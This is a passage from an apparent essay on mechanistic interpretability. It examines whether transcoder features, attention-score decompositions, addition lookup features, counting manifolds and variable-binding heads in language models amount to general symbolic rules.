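TopK keeps the $k$ most active features and sets the rest to zero. The new term, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, takes the whole input vector to the output without using any features.

Adding a skip connection to the transcoder improved the fit. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, substituting a plain transcoder with 32 active features raised the loss by 1.23%, while a skip transcoder raised it by 0.73%. With 64 active features, the increases were 1.46% and 0.59%. Oddly, the plain transcoder did worse with more active features, so the exact sizes of these increases may not mean much. The skip transcoder's features were about as easy to interpret as the plain transcoder's. On larger models, Paulo and colleagues compared skip transcoders only with autoencoders, which also did worse.

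A likely reason is that a sparse transcoder responds to small changes in its input along too few directions. As long as the same 32 features stay active, it can respond along at most 32, while an MLP in Pythia, whose vectors have 768 numbers, can respond along many more. The skip matrix can respond along all 768. Paulo and colleagues believe that it also keeps the features from redundantly imitating the linear part of the MLP.

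The improvement concedes something about closure. Write the input as a sum of features plus a leftover part $r$ that they fail to capture. Then

$$W_{\text{skip}}\,x = \sum_i f_i\, W_{\text{skip}}\, d_i + W_{\text{skip}}\, r$$

The first part is still a set of rules over features, as it is for an attention head. But every active feature now has an effect through the skip matrix, so the list of rules is no longer short. The skip matrix also passes on whatever the features leave out. Each output therefore mixes in a little of everything in the input, so we would hesitate to say that this computation works like a symbol system applying rules to symbols.

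This matters little if the matrix mostly strengthens what is already in the stream. It matters more if the matrix rotates one set of directions into another, because a plain transcoder can only approximate that with many separate features, as in the Apollo essay's example of the rotated curve. Paulo and colleagues left the analysis of the matrix to future work, but they expect that it won't get in the way of tracing circuits. That is probably right as far as drawing the circuit goes, since a linear path is easy to include in a graph.

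*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) suggests that the linear part matters for neurons too. Its replacement models keep only an MLP's most active neurons and add small trained corrections. With only a corrected output matrix, they explained less of the variance than transcoders did, but with a linear skip matrix added, they explained more. All the neuron versions preserved the model's predictions substantially better than transcoders did. Shi and colleagues describe a proposal that goes further and replaces features with a sparse mixture of linear maps, each applying to only a few inputs. The basic unit in that scheme is an operation on a vector, and it need not have a symbol to operate on.

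### Weights between features that never meet

Even the plain wire of the residual stream causes a problem, because all the features share it. For a cross-layer transcoder, the fixed weight from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ at the same position is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,\ell},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle$$

Ameisen and colleagues call this dot product a virtual weight. With millions of directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions, almost none of these dot products are exactly zero. So nearly every feature has a weight to nearly every later one, including features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call such weights interference.

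In the 18-layer model, many of the largest virtual weights of a feature for saying the name of a game were to features with no clear connection to games. In a broader check, 1,000 features were sampled, and connected pairs were checked for how often they were active together in about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. Some of these pairs may be active together in text outside the sample.

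To filter out interference, they multiply each weight by a measure of how active the source is when the target is active:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

Here $i$ is the source, $j$ is the target, and the averages run over a large body of text. The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. For the game feature, the connections that ranked highest after this correction were much easier to interpret. The following invented numbers show how it works and where it goes wrong:

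| Source feature | Virtual weight | Average source activation when the target is active | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate frisbee | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Tax law | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Common noun | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Recipe | −5 | 0 | 0 |

The correction rightly removes "tax law", which never occurs with the target. But it ranks "common noun" first despite its tiny weight, because that feature is active so often. It also removes "recipe", which may be inactive alongside the target because it switches the target off. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge both defects. The correction also covers only the residual stream and leaves out everything that passes through attention.

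Interference doesn't break closure by itself, because the unwanted contributions come from features, but it makes the rules less like entries in a table. Suppose 200 unrelated features are active with strength 1, and each has a weight of 0.02 to the target, positive or negative at random. Their total is typically about 0.02 × √200, or 0.28, in either direction. In the invented example for the Dallas prompt, that is almost as much as "Texas" contributed. A rule that takes "Texas" to "say Austin" would then have small exceptions that depend on everything else in the sentence, which is close to what Smolensky predicted.

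Unused weights also make the interventions harder to interpret. When researchers force a feature on in a context where it never occurs, some of the effects may come from connections that play no part in the model's ordinary behavior.

### The missing half of attention

Because an attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, it shows what moved from one position to another but not why.

A description of a classical machine would be seriously incomplete if it left out how the machine selects its operands. Suppose someone records which digits reach the addition table during 47 + 38. The record correctly shows a 7 and an 8, then a 4, a 3 and a carry, but it doesn't include the instruction to start at the right and move one column left each time. That instruction is as much a part of the program as the table is, because a machine that used the same table but started at the left would go wrong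 whenever a column produced a carry.

Ameisen and colleagues give two examples in which this omission makes their graphs nearly useless. In the simpler one, Haiku reads "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" and continues with "Sally". The graph has edges from "Sally" features at the earlier mention to "say Sally" features and the "Sally" logit. It therefore attributes the answer to the presence of "Sally" earlier in the text, but "visiting" appears earlier too, and the graph doesn't explain why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than another word. Research on small attention-only models had already explained this kind of repetition by identifying induction heads, which attend to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backward here.

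The other example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)" and to the letter B itself, but does not show how the model picked 1945. Ameisen and colleagues then found three features that are active on the correct option, and showed through interventions that these features were crucial.

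These gaps do not yet show that closure fails. In the original model, the attention pattern depends on the residual stream, which contains the features. Closure depends on whether the features are enough to determine the pattern.

### Splitting a score into pairs

Attention weights come from scores. The score for a pair of positions is the dot product of a query vector from the position that receives information and a key vector from the position that might supply some. Both vectors are linear functions of the residual stream (again with normalization held fixed). We can therefore write each stream as a sum of features and multiply out the product. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the result as

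$$s = \sum_i \sum_j z_i z_j\, s_{ij} + \text{bias terms}, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of a feature at the query position, and $z_j$ is the activation of a feature at the key position. Their contributions to the query and key vectors are $q_i$ and $k_j$, and those vectors have $d_{\text{head}}$ dimensions. $s_{ij}$ depends only on weights. If the query feature has strength 2, the key feature has strength 1.5, and $s_{ij}$ is 0.8, the pair adds 2.4 to the score. If either feature is absent, the pair adds nothing. Attention scores can therefore test for two premises at once, which the heads' output matrices cannot do.

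Kamath and colleagues applied this decomposition to Haiku. They also wanted to know which heads carried each edge, but this was impractical with transcoders because an edge could pass through billions of possible sequences of heads. So they trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between features in adjacent layers. No edge then passed through more than one head in sequence, and they could record how much each head contributed. Because this method lacks the transcoders' linear account of the MLPs, edges that pass through MLPs may hold only for the prompt studied.

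"Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions" reports that, for the Aunt Sally prompt, the relevant heads score a position higher if it contains any name, and higher still if the name belongs to an aunt or uncle. The features that mark "Sally" as an aunt's name get their information from the preceding word, through heads that pair "first name" features with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.".

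To test this, researchers scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where they entered the attention scores of the chosen heads. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. Whatever the heads would have carried from "Sally" was still there, so the experiment separates control (where heads attend) from content (what they carry). The effect required changing between 3 and 10% of the model's heads, apparently because later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When the other heads' attention patterns were frozen, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

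In a version where the model has to supply "Sue" after "Aunt Mary", two feature pairings contribute independently. "Mary" features at the query match features for the word after "Mary", and features for an aunt's or uncle's name match each other. Pairing "Mary" features with the aunt features contributes little. The heads therefore respond to particular combinations of features, as rules with two premises would.

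For the multiple-choice question, the "correct answer" features on the key side raise the attention scores of the heads that retrieve the letter. These features raise the scores somewhat regardless of what is at the query position, and more when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by suppressing the features on option B and adding them to A or C. They could not trace all the inputs to the "correct answer" features, because error nodes obscured those from the question.

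### When attention does the comparing

Attention does more than retrieve operands. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and to the same question with "red" in place of "yellow". They expected the model to work out the color of a banana and compare it with the stated color, but found no clear evidence of this.

The answer "yes" depended on a feature for plausible properties of things, and "no" on a feature for discordant statements. Both features got strong input from the position of "banana". The active features there differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers. The answers differed because different attention heads attended to "banana". When the color was yellow, "concordance" heads attended there, and their output activated the feature for plausible properties. When it was red, "discordance"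 heads attended there and activated the feature for discordant statements. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered those of the discordance heads, and pairing "red" with "banana" had the opposite effect.

To check this, the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in these heads' queries. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from "yes" to "no". The same heads also seemed to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

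This is the clearest case of frozen attention breaking closure. The features active at "banana" aren't enough to predict which feature they will activate next, because that depends on which heads attend to them. Selecting the operand is itself the comparison here. Adding pairs of features to the account largely restores closure, since the color and the fruit are both features and together determine which heads attend.

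Some gaps remain. Softmax turns scores into weights, so each position's weight depends on the scores at all positions. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 3 and ten other positions have a score of 1. "Sally" then gets a weight of 0.42. If one of the others rises to 3, the weight drops to 0.31, although nothing about "Sally" has changed. The features at every position can therefore matter, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find which other positions are important. Many models also build the distance between two positions into the score without storing it in the residual stream. That seems harmless for a symbolic account, since a tape machine's rules also depend on where its symbols are, but Kamath and colleagues did not study the effect of position. Whatever the autoencoders fail to capture also enters the scores, and it can combine with every feature on the other side of the query-key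 product.

### Replacing the heads

The individual head may also be the wrong unit. A head can take part in many unrelated operations, as a neuron can in many features, and several heads can share one operation. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, therefore trained a replacement for attention layers called Lorsa. It uses about 6,000 small heads per layer for Pythia-160M, compared with 12 in the original model, and about 32,000 for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 32. Each small head reads one direction and writes one direction, and only 64 or 128 of them are active at a position. About a quarter of the learned heads correspond to operations that the original model spreads over several heads.

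The small heads were about as interpretable as autoencoder features. They scored higher in six of 24 comparisons and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. Many specialize in ways that the original heads do not, such as repeating only the word "you".

When Llama computes "36+62=", three small heads bring information about the first number to the last position. One is active if the number is between 27 and 43, another if its last digit is 4, 5 or 6, and the third if its last digit is 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. The number arrives as three overlapping descriptions rather than as the digits 3 and 6, which a calculator would copy. These descriptions can still be symbols, though people don't usually write numbers this way.

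Lorsa simplifies what a head carries much more than how it decides where to attend. He and colleagues tried to shrink the query and key vectors too, but performance dropped significantly, so they kept the original size and had groups of 64 or 128 small heads share them. They report that most of the small heads are inactive and that Lorsa's errors resemble those of autoencoders trained on the same layers, so replacing attention with Lorsa may leave out much the same information as the autoencoders do. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for a Qwen-3 model that combine these heads with transcoder features.

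Another approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that most of its attention weights become zero. Over ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution. In one example, five heads did what took more than 40 in the ordinary model. This shows that a model can work with much simpler routing, but not that the ordinary model's routing is that simple underneath.

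Researchers have also begun to write attention as explicit rules. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) treats each pair of features as a template to match against the input, with a weight for how much a match raises or lowers an output feature. This is close to what a classicist would ask for if the pairs are the right units, but they may not be. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a way to find the features that attention scores depend on without using a sparse dictionary, so these features may differ from the ones that transcoders learn.

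He et al. suggest that some attention operations may be inherently multidimensional. An induction head has to compare the current word with the word before each earlier position, whatever that word is. A list of feature pairs would need a separate entry for "Aunt", "Uncle" and every other word, whereas a single matrix could make the comparison for all of them.

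## Whether the operations are general rules

The generality condition requires the same operation to apply to every token of the right form. A single matrix that compares any word with earlier words meets this condition, but a list with separate entries for "Aunt" and "Uncle" does not, even if it produces the same output.

A transformer meets part of this condition by design, because it uses the same weights at every position in a text. A step from one feature to another therefore works the same way at the fifth word as at the fiftieth, much as the column-addition program uses one table for every column. But each layer has its own weights, so a model that uses the same operation at two depths has to learn it twice. The design also doesn't determine how broad the features are, and a rule about a very narrow feature covers few cases.

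### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good place to look for general rules because researchers can run a model on every problem of a given size. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which it completes with 95. For each feature active at the equals sign, they plotted its activation on all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Each plot completely describes the feature's activity on these problems. The plots also exposed mistakes in their labels. For instance, they had labeled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, based on ordinary text, but the plot showed that it represents adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9.

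The attribution graph for 36 + 59 has three main paths. One deals only with last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for "6 + 9", which activates features for sums ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues call "6 + 9" a lookup table feature, because it works like one entry in an addition table. The other two paths deal with size, one more precisely than the other. In Lindsey and colleagues' example, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds into one for sums near 92. Combining this with the last digit gives 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. Almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers.

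Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by setting one group of features at a time to the negative of its original value. Suppressing the features for either number's last digit suppressed the whole last-digit path, including "6 + 9", but left the estimate near 92 mostly intact. Suppressing the features for either number's rough size did the reverse.

When "ends in 6" was suppressed, Haiku confidently answered 98. It kept the tens digit, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the 9 twice. If so, suppressing "ends in 9" should give 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading much into the exact digits. The experiments do support the claim that the model computes the size and the last digit separately, since the last digit can go wrong while the size stays right.

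### Why the sum takes two steps

The lookup features follow from how thresholds work. If a feature reads both numbers directly, its total input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second:

$$p(a,b) = g(a) + h(b)$$

For any such feature,

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

because both sides add up the same four contributions. Suppose a feature for "sum = 5" has a threshold of 1 and receives 1.5 for 1 + 4 and 1.5 for 2 + 3. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must then also total 3, so at least one of them is 1.5 or more. The feature will be active for a sum of 4 or a sum of 6, which is wrong. No choice of weights avoids this.

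A feature for a single pair of digits doesn't have this problem. Suppose a "6 + 9" feature receives an input of 1 if the first number ends in 6 and another 1 if the second ends in 9. With a threshold of 1.5, it is active only when both are true. A later feature can then detect sums ending in 5 by taking input from "6 + 9", "7 + 8" and the other such pairs. Ameisen and colleagues found these connections in the fixed weights between features. The same constraint applies to the model's own neurons, so the intermediate step probably isn't an artifact of the transcoder.

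### A table instead of a carry

Lindsey and colleagues prompted Haiku to explain how it got 95. Its explanation was that it added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1. The graph for the answer 95 in that conversation contained the same kinds of features as before, so the explanation describes the method taught in school rather than the one Haiku used.

Column addition uses the carry to determine whether the tens digit is 8 or 9, but Haiku seems to use an estimate of the sum's size, 92, which is closer to 95 than to 85. This works only if the estimate is off by less than 5. With an estimate of 89, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong even though every lookup was right, which cannot happen in column addition.

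Haiku's use of a table doesn't show that it lacks general rules, since the column-addition program is also mostly a table. There are only ten digits, so a rule for adding two of them can hardly be more than a list of cases. Generality depends on how widely each entry applies. The "6 + 9" feature ignores the tens digits, so it applies to many problems, including 36 + 59, 16 + 29 and 86 + 49. In this respect it is a general rule with two premises.

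Haiku's feature is still narrower than the matching entry in the column-addition program. To add 61 and 92, the program uses its entry for 6 and 9 in the tens column. Haiku's feature responds to last digits, so it should be inactive for this sum, and Haiku would have to rely on its features for size. Longer numbers would presumably need more of those features, whereas the program's 200 entries handle numbers of any length. Even in the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues count 2,931 features that are prominent in two-digit addition. They conclude that, as seen through transcoders, the models combine several heuristics instead of following one coherent procedure. Haiku thus has many narrow rules for addition, but nobody has found a general one in it.

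### One entry, many uses

The small rules also apply outside written arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found the "6 + 9" feature active in many other kinds of text. One was a table of astronomical measurements in which each observation lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The latest had begun at minute 6, so it would end at about minute 45. Another was a technical passage citing several journal articles, where the feature was active when Haiku had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal was founded was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995.

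For the *Polymer* reference, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for "6 + 9" with one for "9 + 9", and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence for generality, because a feature identified in bare arithmetic had the expected effect in a very different text. But it is only one reference, and the explanation of the rule is incomplete. The model has to recognize that the text calls for addition and find the numbers to add before it can use the lookup, and Lindsey and colleagues leave how it does this to future work.

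Haiku can also use the result of a lookup without stating it. For "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", but features for the type of expression steer the model toward using 9 in the multiplication, and it answers 27. A column-addition program likewise produces the same sum whether that sum is the final answer or an input to another step.

### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

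Digits give addition features a natural breadth, but it is much less clear how broad a feature for words should be. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a true "say during" feature, which would be active on all of them. Each feature they found was active on only some of the prompts, and the features became less general as the dictionary grew.

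Researchers call this feature splitting. A related problem is feature absorption, in which a narrow feature takes over some of the cases that belong to a broad one. The dictionary may then contain a feature for U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles. A rule over that feature would have two exceptions that may not exist in the model.

Feature splitting makes closure and generality hard to satisfy together. Larger dictionaries leave smaller errors, which helps with closure, but their features are narrower, so each rule covers fewer cases. In the extreme, a dictionary with one feature for every text in its training data could reconstruct all of them and contain no general rules.

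Some of the splitting may come from how the dictionary was trained rather than from the model, since training for sparsity favors combined features such as "red square". Suppose two "during" features for different topics write the vectors (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3), and later layers read only the first number. The dictionary has then split one of the model's symbols into two. To check for this, researchers could find the direction that the "during" features share and test whether removing it has the same effect on all twelve prompts. Any features that promote "during" directly must share at least part of a direction, because they all raise the same logit. It is less clear whether "during" features have anything in common earlier in the model.

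### What a supernode adds

Researchers usually deal with narrow features by grouping them into supernodes. A supernode labeled "say during" would restore the general type in the diagram, but the label might reflect only what the researchers see in its members. The best way to check is to choose the members using one prompt and test them on others.

Lindsey and colleagues did a similar experiment, asking Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified three parts of the computation: the operation (finding an opposite), the operand ("small") and the language. When they replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of the question. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", also from an English prompt, it gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing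 the features that detect the language changed the language of the answer but kept the operation and the operand.

The same operation therefore works with different operands and in different languages, as the generality condition requires. The groups had the expected effect on prompts that weren't used to choose them, so they can't be just the researchers' reading of one prompt. But the features within a group are not fully interchangeable. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. The synonym swap also required an unnaturally strong intervention, and the step from "small" to "large" seems to depend partly on attention patterns.

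Many other supernodes have not passed such a test. Ameisen and colleagues point out that different members of a category may be active on different prompts, which makes it hard to study how far a mechanism generalizes. They think dictionaries need a hierarchy that can hold both broad and narrow features, and mention "Matryoshka" autoencoders as one attempt at this. If training produced the broad features, researchers would no longer have to assemble them by hand.

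### Counting characters to the end of a line

Sometimes features are narrow because they divide up a continuous quantity. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to compute how many characters the current line has, how many a line can hold, and whether the next word will fit. Its input consists of tokens rather than characters and doesn't state the width, but by the third line it breaks lines in the right places for every width tested, from 15 to 150 characters.

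Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse dictionary with 10 million features and found ten that respond to the number of characters so far in the line. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, another between about 45 and 65, and the ranges are wider at higher counts. Two or three are active at a time. An attribution graph shows these features combining with features for the width of the previous line to activate features for the distance from the limit. Those features combine with features for the planned next word to predict a line break.

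The ten features lie along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between the averages. In these six dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve, which is a one-dimensional manifold because a single number gives the position along it. The ten features reproduce this curve closely, with small kinks near each feature's direction.

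Interventions show that Haiku uses this space. Removing it early in the model hurt predictions of line breaks much more than predictions of other tokens. In one prompt, the line had 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum". When the researchers replaced the part of the vector that encodes the count with the average for another count, Haiku changed its prediction about whether to break the line.

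Comparing the count with the width depends on the geometry. In a simplified version with two dimensions, place a count of $i$ at an angle of $i\theta$ on a circle, and a width of $k$ at $k\theta$. An attention head can rotate the count by a fixed amount $\varepsilon\theta$ before taking the dot product, which gives

$$\cos\big((k - i - \varepsilon)\,\theta\big)$$

The dot product is largest when exactly $\varepsilon$ characters remain. If $\theta$ is 2 degrees, $\varepsilon$ is 5 and the width is 50, the dot product is cos 50°, or 0.64, at a count of 20 and reaches 1 at a count of 45. The same rotation works for a width of 80, where the dot product peaks at a count of 75. If the model instead stored the count and the width as single numbers, the dot product would multiply them, and the result would keep growing with the count without marking the end of the line.

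Haiku's real curves are more complicated, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this. Each head attends to the previous line break when the character count is a little below the line width, whatever that width is. Several heads use different offsets because one head can't distinguish every distance. The first head's output, for example, is similar with 5 and 17 characters left. Later, the model represents the remaining characters and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

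### Ten features or one curve

Gurnee and colleagues regard the two descriptions as dual, meaning that the same process can be described as a circuit of discrete features or as a transformation of a curve. That seems fair for reconstruction, but the second description has a clear advantage for generality. With ten features for the count and, say, ten for the width, the attention scores need up to 100 pairwise weights. The rotation explains why those weights fit together and why one head works at any width. Someone who had only the list of pairs would have to treat this as a coincidence. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces in the feature description a complexity tax on the interpretation.

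Haiku represents the count as a position on a curve, with some blur. Neighboring counts have similar vectors, and probes trained to read the count after the second layer were typically off by about five characters. A calculator, by contrast, can use the number 42 without any trace of 41 or 43. A classicist could reply that subtraction is an ordinary symbolic operation and that rules may run over quantities. But the blurred count makes Haiku's subtraction much closer to the numerical processes Smolensky had in mind, even though the operation on the curve is very general.

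Addition may have a similar explanation. Ameisen and colleagues describe work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that a few directions encode a number's size and its remainder when divided by 2, 5, 10 or 100. A model kept much of its accuracy when it had only those directions. Ameisen and colleagues note that some of the less important features in their own graphs could be by-products of such a periodic code. Others, such as features for numbers starting with 95, do not fit it. So the lookup features may also partly divide up a continuous code.

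The features were still useful for finding the curve. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and patching without a graph and made little progress. Their geometric approach also works best when researchers know in advance which quantity to look for, as they do with a count. Follow-up work on open models partly supports their findings. *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports autoencoder features that peak at particular positions in a line, and notes that automatically generated labels often miss the features' role in counting. However, HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), which repeated part of the study on open models, reports a result that differs from the original, so the geometry may differ between models.

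### Rules with variables

Fodor and Pylyshyn's rule for deriving P from P&Q works for any P and Q, including sentences nobody has written before. A lookup table can't do this, because it would need a new entry for each new sentence. A system that applies the rule to any sentence needs variables that can take any value.

Transformers can in principle run such rules. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) designed a language for production systems, which are sets of rules that each pair a condition with an action. In their version, a condition requires certain variables to have certain values, and an action writes values into variables. Compilers turn programs in this language into the weights of a modified transformer. Given one example of a pattern, such as turning "x was V by y" into "V(y, x)", the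 network can apply it to new material, including nonsense strings. Smolensky and colleagues also show that the language can express any computation, which addresses the universality in Newell and Simon's definition.

The operands here are symbols that the designers encoded as vectors. The work used no sparse dictionary, and the network learned nothing from data. Smolensky and colleagues say explicitly that they have not shown how trained language models do such tasks. Their result answers the objection that networks of this general type can't do them, but a trained model might use a quite different method.

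Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in Llama3-70B, an open model. They used random words in patterns such as ABA. After "lamp river lamp" and "chalk moss chalk", for example, the model should complete "fork tide" with "fork". It got 95% of the problems right. They describe three stages, each carried out by a different set of attention heads:

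1. Symbol abstraction heads mark the last word of each example as an A or a B, according to which earlier word it repeats.
2. Symbolic induction heads predict whether an A or a B should come next.
3. Retrieval heads find the word that plays that role in the unfinished example.

To separate a word's role in the pattern from the word itself, the researchers compared prompts with examples like "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. When they copied the outputs of the relevant heads from one prompt into the other, the model's answer shifted toward the pattern of the prompt the outputs came from. Disabling the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero, while disabling the least important heads in the same layers had little effect until almost all of them were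 disabled.

This mechanism is much closer to a classical rule than a lookup for "6 + 9" is, since it works for arbitrary words. But its operands are the outputs of attention heads, which are whole vectors rather than sparse features. They are also imperfect variables, since Yang and colleagues found that the vectors for A and B still carry some information about the particular word. They therefore describe the mechanism as approximate.

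Whether a model learns such a mechanism may depend on its training data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on similar patterns. They computed the average activation for each role, swapped the two averages during a run, and counted how often the model switched to the answer for the other pattern. Models trained with a vocabulary of 500 words or more switched nearly every time, while those trained with 100 words switched in 5% of cases, although they also solved new problems. Training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95%, and much longer training also raised it sharply.

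In another experiment, Li and Webb gave some or all of the words a fixed role during training. When every word had a fixed role, the models still solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly, but exchanging the roles hardly ever changed their answers. With a vocabulary of 100 words, these models failed when the researchers reversed the words' roles. High accuracy on familiar kinds of problems therefore doesn't show that a model follows a general rule, because it may have learned only which words usually go where.

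Like sparse features, the operands in these experiments are directions, but the researchers computed them by averaging over prompts whose roles they already knew. The small transformers also reproduced only the first of the three stages in Llama. Surprisingly, a plain MLP without attention responded to the exchange of roles just as reliably, and nobody yet knows how it implements the roles.

### Following a chain of assignments

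Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, tested variables more directly. They trained a 12-layer transformer on short programs with lines such as "b=8", "q=b" and "z=q", and asked it for the value of one variable. Finding the value took up to four steps, and the programs included other chains of assignments as distractions. The model eventually got more than 99.9% of new programs right.

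Before the model learned to follow the chains, it spent a long period mostly giving the number on the first or second line, which was right 56% of the time. To trace how it followed them, Wu and colleagues ran a second copy of each program with a different number at the start of the chain, and moved activations from that run into the original. In many programs, the new number's influence passed from one line of the chain to the next. But when the answer was on the first line, the model often still moved it directly to the end, as it had with the earlier shortcut. The general method of following chains built on this shortcut and did not fully replace it.

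The operation is only partly general across steps. One attention head carries out most of the first step, and three others carry out most of the second and third. One of those three, head 8.3, takes part in both the second and third steps, so the model reuses some machinery. But it has no single loop that runs once for each assignment, which is what we would expect of a network that passes through each layer only once. Such a model can be right every time without applying one rule throughout.

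The operations in this case act on residual-stream vectors at particular tokens and on the outputs of heads. Wu and colleagues describe the stream as an addressable memory, and their experiments support that description without dividing the stream's contents into sparse features. A transcoder trained on the same model might learn one feature for "the value is 8" that works at every step. Or it might learn a different feature for each step, or for each pair of variable and value, in which case the operation would be more general than the features used to describe it.
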